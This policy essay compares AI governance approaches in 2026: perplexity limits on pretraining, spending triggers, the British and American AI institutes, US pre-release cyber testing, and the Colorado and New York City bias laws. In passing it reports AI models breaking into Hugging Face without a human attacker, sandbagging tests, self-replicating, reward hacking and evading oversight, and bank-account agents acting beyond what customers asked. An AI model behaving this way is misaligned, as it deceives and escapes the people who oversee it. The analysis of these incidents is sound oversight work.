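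The measure is attractive after a year like 2026 because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as compute. OpenAI published results for 13 models tested on the same unseen sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with their colleague Tom Cunningham at the evaluation group METR, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A compute threshold would capture little of this acceleration if it came mainly from better methods. The sample is small, though, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sharp bend in the curve is a measurement artifact.

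Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he said he did not know what they would be. He proposed that companies commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. His proposal is closer to a falsification trigger than anything in the compute laws, because it would specify in advance what people must learn before the rule relaxes.

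Kaplan welcomed the data but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change the figure by altering how they train or test a model. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, since a model can learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend.

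The history of OpenAI's models supports the worry about reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the models became far more capable. A company that obeyed a loss limit during those years could have made nearly all the same progress. Nobody has tested how firms would behave under such a limit, but they would have a clear incentive to improve their models without lowering loss, and they already know how to do so.

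Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal and asked for limits based on other measurements as well. Kaplan's objection is therefore strongest against a limit on loss alone, which a legislature might adopt if it wanted one simple number.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own code, and *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose that two models have the same total loss of 900 on the same passage. If one model's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other's divides it into 1,300, its average is 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's window even though it is no more capable. An auditor could solve this part of the problem by testing both models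 on the same documents and dividing total loss by the number of characters.

Deliberate manipulation of a perplexity limit would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If a company then broke the limit, or the limit expired, its models' capabilities could jump, and someone could steal the unused discoveries in the meantime.

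They still support the proposal as one part of a wider system, since an incomplete standard would slow development somewhat and companies could improve it. They would like it much better if it also limited algorithmic progress and had an independent party judge compliance.

Kaplan's alternative, as Radar Digital describes it, combines three measurements: what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. The tests would come after reinforcement learning, so they would cover any capability gained from it. But regulators would lose the early warning that made compute attractive, and they would have to trust that the tests bring out everything a model can do.

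### Rules aimed at companies

If the danger can move from pretraining to reinforcement learning and then to inference, lawmakers may do better to regulate the organisation that does all three. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research, which would cover a developer whatever the size of its individual models. The rules could also govern how the company protects its systems and uses them internally before release.

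California's SB 53 regulates partly by company size. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the bill as a requirement for the largest AI companies, and the final law includes a $500 million revenue test. But that test applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company with $50 billion in revenue and excellent models just below that threshold would not be covered. Dropping the compute condition would solve this, but legislators would then have to define which rich companies count as AI developers.

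A company trigger would not have prevented the weakness that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, because SB 53's reporting duties were too narrow. The law already covered OpenAI, but the incident fell outside its definition of what the company had to report. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

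Lawmakers could also place duties on the cloud companies that run models for everyone else. Ansari's *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI at the point of use, and judges that the technology for 15 is already in commercial service. None of them would work adequately against a powerful state that ran the models itself, and they are less effective when people run downloaded models on their own machines. Monitoring use is also far more intrusive than monitoring training, because officials or their contractors would examine what people ask.

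Rules based on company size can also miss developers that follow the leaders. If a leading developer spends $300 million on compute to reach a dangerous capability in 2026, then at sixfold efficiency gains and constant prices, another firm could reach it for $50 million in 2027 and about $8 million in 2028. Both figures are far below a trigger of $1 billion a year. A spending trigger would therefore identify the companies likely to reach a new danger first and miss most of those that arrive later. To find the later ones, regulators would need another signal, perhaps a compute threshold low enough to cover small developers. Such a threshold could cover a large number of models, since Kumar and Manning expect more than 100 above even the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

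## Institutes and controls built on misuse and national security

A compute threshold flags a model before anyone knows what it can do. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test models' capabilities directly. Both governments announced the institutes in November 2023 as part of broad programmes on AI risk, and by June 2025 had renamed them and put national security at the centre of their work.

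### The British institute

The idea for the UK's AI Safety Institute came out of a Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them. In *AI Safety Institute*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from AI. This is hardly a threat model, since a surprise can come from anywhere. The early plans were just as broad. The government promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed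 four areas of testing: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. It also noted that the institute was not a regulator. In 2024 the institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts.

In February 2025, 15 months after the launch, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office and was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

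Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the launch statement, though it may fairly describe what most of the researchers were doing. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus. In a written statement the same day (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the government warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, so loss of control remained a concern after the name change.

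The AI Security Institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. It listed cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its research areas, and UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* adds societal resilience and human influence. The institute has also studied hazards that don't require a hostile user. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on tests of self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Some models could also deliberately underperform in a test when prompted to, though researchers had not seen any model try either behaviour spontaneously. The institute has since published a study of AI persuasion in *Science* and a five-language benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask.

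The clearest loss is work on bias. How much the institute gave up is uncertain, because promising work in a launch statement is not the same as having a research programme.

### The American institute

The US government placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shortly after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order was broad, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs among its concerns, alongside safety. After President Trump revoked the order, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

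The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also assess rival countries' AI systems, including for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. This mandate is mostly about national security, although Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation.

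CAISI's mandate does not mention loss of control. The words "such as" leave room for it, but the instruction to look for covert behaviour applies only to adversaries' systems. An American model that deceived its American developer would fall much less clearly within the mandate, even though the developer would face the same problem of covert behaviour.

| Hazard | UK institute, 2023 | UK institute since February 2025 | CAISI since June 2025 |
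|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Fraud and similar crime | As part of misuse | Yes, with its own team | Not named |
| Persuasion and influence | As part of societal impacts | Yes | Foreign influence only |
| Bias | Yes | Excluded as a focus | Not named |

People disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The testing does seem to have continued, as MacKenzie's view suggests.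 Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government models to test before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. But the purpose seems to have shifted as Carvao described. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that covered how often they repeated Chinese government narratives, as well as their security and performance.

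### From voluntary testing to control over release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company kept it from general release. The British institute found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*.

The US government reacted within two months. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May and that Trump signed the final version on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. The signed order allows 30 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

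Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials run classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can fix weaknesses early. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

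On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice it forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The controls apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and no formal test or agreed threshold supported them. The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

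OpenAI's next release followed a similar course. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the same article. The White House disputes this description. An official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

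American developers do not need a formal licence to release a model, but they know that the government can take it off the market afterwards, so they have a strong reason to ask first. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a compulsory scheme without a statute, so informal pressure may be the only kind available. The case for calling this licensing rests on the experience of two companies in one summer, but it does not come only from the administration's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that favours fast technological progress, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary" approval regime, a judgment its author had already made when Trump signed it.

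The government finished the detailed framework in early August and has refused to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether companies are following a rule or responding to individual requests.

### How the security framing selects evidence and partners

CAISI's instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks favours dangers that a tester can show in a laboratory. A hacking test gives a fairly clear answer in days, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that a chatbot will make some users dependent on it over two years, or that a hiring tool will disadvantage applicants in a region where nobody has used it yet. The wording therefore excludes slow and statistical harms without anyone having to argue that they are unimportant.

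Classification further limits the evidence, because outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is in the right place. The NSA has a good reason to keep its tests secret, since a published list of hard hacking tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor objected that most staff at the laboratories lack the security clearance to learn how the system works. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that classified triggers, like compute, should serve as a first filter, which regulators would combine with incident reports, checks on how widely a model is used, and the authority to revise the criteria.

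The order also assigns development of the tests to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, while NIST, CAISI's parent body, takes part only through consultation with the commerce secretary. The AI Now Institute raised a related concern about Britain in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, arguing that frontier models inside defence systems carry their own security risks and that an institute working with the Ministry of Defence would have to be willing to criticise its partner.

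The British institute has kept publishing its findings and testing software since it took on the security mandate, so such a mandate doesn't have to bring secrecy. Its more serious weakness is that it has no legal power to demand access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access returned after 17 days. An administration that treats advanced models as security assets may keep them even from an ally's testers.

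### The case for a security mandate

Cyber capability is probably the best-documented danger that AI poses today. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) contains a warning from two British ministers to business leaders that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. In November 2026, US senators wrote to the director of national intelligence that AI had uncovered serious decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Governments and companies had taken sites offline to repair them. The senators also cited a series of cyberattacks in Japan, but they did not show what part AI had played, so this is weaker evidence.

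Governments also have tools that suit this danger. They can prosecute hackers, order their own agencies to install patches and warn utilities about a flaw before criminals hear of it. The AI models that help attackers also help defenders. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. It is much less clear what a testing institute could do about job losses, for example, beyond measuring them.

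The controls can only delay access to dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The American framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does not cover the Chinese models that its designers worry about. A delay of a few months may still help if defenders use the time to install patches.

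### Harms without an attacker

The same Senate letter describes a case that fits the misuse theory badly. Major US banks have found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts, and sometimes they cannot tell whether the customer or a criminal sent the agent. A customer's own agent might also be doing something the customer never asked for. The bank can block the agent in every case, but the police have someone to look for only if a criminal sent it.

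No human attacker directed OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face. Under the June order, the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which presumes a person with a criminal purpose. The order also defines covered models by cyber capability alone. Mythos would easily qualify, but a model that was dangerous because it evaded oversight or was exceptionally good at designing pathogens would not qualify unless it could also hack. In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited that summer's loss-of-control incidents and asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits.

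A harm such as bias falls further outside the security mandate because it often involves neither an attacker nor a misbehaving model. Supporters of the narrower institutes can cite Frazier's argument that existing law covers discrimination, and add that a small technical staff should not try to do everything. This division of labour is reasonable if another body can examine the models, but neither government named one when it announced the change.

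### What explains the change of mission

When the British government dropped bias from its institute's mandate in 2025, it already had evidence that AI could cause harms outside security. It cited the 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report to support the institute's work on loss of control, and that report also covered bias and privacy. Ministers had full authority to keep those subjects, and they published no evidence that bias had become less serious.

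Politics explains the timing better. Lutnick's announcement came less than five months after a new president took office promising to remove restrictions on AI. In Britain, the Labour government inherited an institute that the Conservatives had founded, and it presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth as well as security. Both decisions may have been good ones, but neither can have been based on the Mythos model, the strongest evidence for the security theory, which appeared 14 months after the British renaming and ten months after the American one.

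The institutes were easy to redirect, which is more evidence against early lock-in, but in each case the stated mission became narrower. Returning to the broader mission would need another political decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make this point about a much more modest proposal, that the British institute should help build up the country's AI testing industry.

Loss of control is a better test of whether these regimes can adapt. After the incidents of summer 2026, the British government said in October that it would consider reporting of near misses and stronger protection against AI systems that evade human oversight. It plans to do this through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so the measures could catch a rogue agent in a power network but miss one that harms people elsewhere. In the United States,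 the director of national intelligence chairs the White House task force on superintelligence. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, two senators, one from each party, have urged him to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety as well as to cyber threats.

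## Laws against algorithmic discrimination in Colorado and New York City

When the British and American institutes dropped bias from their stated missions, their supporters could argue that other laws dealt with it. New York City and Colorado had each passed one. New York City has enforced its law since July 2023, but Colorado repealed its law in May 2026, before any of its duties took effect.

### How software comes to discriminate

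A hiring program trained on records of the people an employer hired in the past will favour whatever those people had in common, including things that have nothing to do with the job. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program after engineers found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Deleting sex and race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other facts can stand in for them. In a segregated city, for example, a person's race can often be guessed from their home address. Illinois now forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

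American law separates *disparate treatment*, where an employer treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, from *disparate impact*, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. Software mostly raises concerns about disparate impact, since it can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. It can also spread a bias further than a prejudiced manager could, because hundreds of employers may buy the same program. Applicants see only their own rejections, so they can't tell that the program rejects people like them more often.

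### New York City's audits and the impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, addresses this last problem by requiring employers to measure the pattern. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

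The main measure in the audit is the *impact ratio*. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool selects 150 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the tool had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have picked 120 of them, 30 more than it did.

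New York City's law sets no minimum audit result. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that it imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. The employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, though, so rejected applicants could use a poor published result as evidence in a lawsuit.

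The ratio can also miss a disparity. When a tool scores people but doesn't select them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If a tool scores 200 men and 200 women, and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 40 people, and 30 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33.

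Pooling causes a similar problem. The city's rules allow employers that use the same tool to rely on one audit of their combined data:

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| B | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| A and B together | 350 of 1,100 | 325 of 1,100 | 0.93 |

Employer A could post the 0.93, although the tool selects its female applicants half as often as its male ones.

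*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the range of groups that audits cover among the main difficulties. They work for a company that sells auditing software, but the gap in coverage is clear from New York City's law, which requires tests for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability.

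### How employers could decide they were exempt

Local Law 144 applies only to a tool that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines this phrase narrowly in its rules. As DLA Piper explains, a tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds.

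An employer can easily avoid the second test without changing much. Suppose an employer bases 45% of each candidate's total on an interview, 40% on the software's score and 15% on experience. The test doesn't apply, because the software's score is not the most heavily weighted criterion. But if interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80 out of 100, while the software's scores run from 40 to 90, the interview can move most candidates' totals by at most 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 points, and the software can move them by 0.40 × 50 = 20. If the candidates also have similar experience, the software's score largely determines who gets the job, but the test doesn't require the employer to have an audit.

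Nobody checks this classification in advance. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered" and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

The best early record is *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a study in which students looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audits at 18, about 5%, and notices to candidates at 13. An employer with no posted audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this result, because an outsider can't tell which explanation applies. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Perhaps those tools were fair, or perhaps employers with worse results stopped using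 the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

Supporters of the law can fairly reply that 18 employers published audits, which no employer anywhere had been required to do before. It would also count as a success if an employer quietly dropped a biased tool to avoid an embarrassing audit, but this would not show up in a survey of websites.

### The comptroller's audit and what followed

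In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper reports that when auditors called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible problems. When it made its decisions, the department did not use its own workbook for these reviews or the technical experts at another city office.

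Better call routing would be of limited help, because candidates know to complain only if an employer tells them about the tool, and an employer that has decided its tool is exempt does not tell them. The department therefore receives no complaints about the employers whose exemption decisions most need checking. This failure of intake would have happened even if the theory of risk behind the law were entirely correct.

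The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. A change of mayor then altered the department's prospects more than the audit had. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, to lead it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots. WilmerHale is a law firm that sells this kind of advice, so it has some reason to overstate the risk. Levine's early priorities include subscriptions and pricing as well as algorithmic decisions, so hiring audits will have to compete for investigators.

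The city has also begun to collect evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The study could find harms that an impact ratio leaves out, such as those caused by scheduling software.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado made companies responsible for preventing discrimination, and its law covered far more than hiring. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. (The European Union's AI Act has a comparable list of high-risk uses.) It protected people from unlawful disadvantage on a dozen named grounds, including age, disability and limited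 English, and on any other ground protected by state or federal law.

Companies that built or used these systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A company using such a system had to run a risk management programme and, every year, complete an impact assessment and check each system for discrimination. If it discovered discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. Courts would presume that a company that did all this had taken reasonable care, unless the state showed otherwise. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could avoid much of the paperwork.

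Colorado's design was good for learning because the state would have received reports from the companies that held the data, whereas New York's department waits for complaints from people who mostly don't know they have grounds to complain. But it also had the weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in duties that depend on what a company finds, since companies could avoid looking. The yearly reviews were supposed to prevent this, but nobody got to see whether they would.

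Colorado's law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, legislators had been trying to revise it since Governor Jared Polis signed it. They couldn't agree on how, so they postponed it to 30 June 2026.

### The lawsuit and the federal government

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop the law. The company claimed that the law interfered with free speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague to follow and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI called developing a model an "expressive act" and argued that Colorado would force it to change its training data to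 suit the state's opinions. This free speech argument seems weak for the systems the law was mainly about, because a program that ranks mortgage applicants expresses very little, and the law already exempted general chatbots with a policy against discriminatory content, unless somebody used them to help make a consequential decision.

The equal protection argument is more serious, and the federal government took it up two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that companies could not prevent unintended disparities between groups without taking race and sex into account, which would itself be discrimination. It also objected to the law's exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen an applicant pool "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Officials also accused Colorado of forcing "woke DEI ideology" on companies.

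The tension between reducing racial disparities and treating people the same regardless of race is older than AI. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. But a company can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race. If zip codes don't help predict who will do the job well, for example, it can remove them from everyone's score. It needs data on race to notice the problem, but not to decide about any individual. Colorado's definition was also limited to *unlawful* disadvantage, so it relied heavily on what courts already prohibited. The diversity exemption was harder to defend because it excused unequal treatment in only one direction.

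The legislature acted before any court settled these questions. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Senate Bill 26-189 was before the legislature by 1 May and passed on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

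### What Colorado removed and what it kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the whole of the earlier law:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Software whose output is more than a minor factor in such a decision and affects the result |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of its own, but other discrimination laws still apply |
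| Search for bias | Risk programme, yearly assessment and review | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | None |
| Notice to the person | Before the decision, with reasons after an unfavourable one | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable one |
| Review by a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

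The new law covers almost the same decisions as the 2024 law, but it drops legal services, and most health care providers no longer have to follow the main rules except when they make employment decisions. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on their use of algorithms counted as complying with the 2024 law, and the new law treats them in much the same way. Legislators removed the duty of care and every requirement that would have made companies look for bias. With those gone, the main protections are disclosure and human review, which are sometimes presented as new although the 2024 law already had versions of both.

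The trigger also became narrower. The 2024 law applied if a system could change the outcome of a decision. The new law applies only if the system's output did affect the outcome, which is harder for an outsider to show.

Some of the changes protect people better. The new law defines meaningful human review as review by someone who has the training and authority to overturn the decision, looks at the underlying evidence, and does not simply accept the software's answer. It divides liability between the company that built a system and the company that used it according to their share of the fault, and it cancels contract terms that would let either pass on the cost of its own discrimination. This should make it harder to sell cheap software under contracts that leave the buyer with all the risk.

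Colorado's 2024 law was about a result, discrimination, while the new one is mostly about procedure. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has shifted its attention from the technology to the results it produces, but the change seems closer to the opposite. A company that sends every notice on time, keeps its records for three years and offers a proper review will have complied with the new law, even if its software rejects twice as many Black applicants as white ones. Anyone challenging that outcome would have to sue under Colorado's older discrimination law, without the yearly assessments that might have supplied evidence.

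The state will also learn little on its own. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. From 2028, the attorney general must tell the legislature how many cases the office has brought and how many companies got time to fix a violation, but these counts will be as hard to interpret as California's yearly summary of incidents.

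### The draft rules and a separate law on chatbots

Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, has to write the rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. His office published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The most important provision may be a presumption about when software has "materially influenced" a decision. That phrase helps determine whether the Colorado law applies, as "substantially assist" does in New York. If the rule requires companies to show that their software did not materially influence a decision, they will find it harder to exempt themselves the way New York's employers could.

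Business groups want to narrow the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, that parts of the draft go beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. He also objects that the attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that would not bind the office later. This complaint is reasonable because companies would get the final rules shortly before they had to obey them. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly asked for stronger rules.

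The same rulemaking covers a second statute, HB 26-1263, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act. The decision-making law exempts chatbots not intended for consequential decisions if a usage policy forbids using them that way, so the legislature needed another law to regulate them. No definition of a consequential decision, such as denying someone a loan or a job, would cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm. The second law has its own account of the danger, and adding it alongside the first is an example of what Kathleen Thelen called layering. Layering lets a state respond to a new harm without giving up its theory of the old one, but only after someone has noticed the harm and the legislature has passed a law.

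### Harms that fall between the two approaches

In the earlier example, the tool passed over 310 women, and at men's selection rate it would have passed over 280, but nobody can identify the 30 who lost out. Under Colorado's new law, each of the 310 could receive an explanation and ask a person to review the decision. The reviewer would see one application at a time, and each rejection might look sensible because many of those women would have been rejected anyway. An audit on New York's model would find the disparity but would not help any of the 310. Colorado's 2024 law tried to provide both individual recourse and a way to detect group disparities.

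Neither approach deals well with people who never get as far as a decision. If an advertising system shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men, the women who never saw it don't apply, so New York's selection rates don't include them. Colorado's new law states that advertising, marketing and search are not consequential decisions.

A tool can also be equally bad for everyone. If software rejects good candidates at random, the impact ratio will be close to 1, and New York's audit will not detect the problem. Colorado's right to correct wrong data and ask for a human review is more useful here. That suggests its legislators have moved to a somewhat different theory, in which the harm is a decision that nobody will explain or reconsider, whoever it affects.

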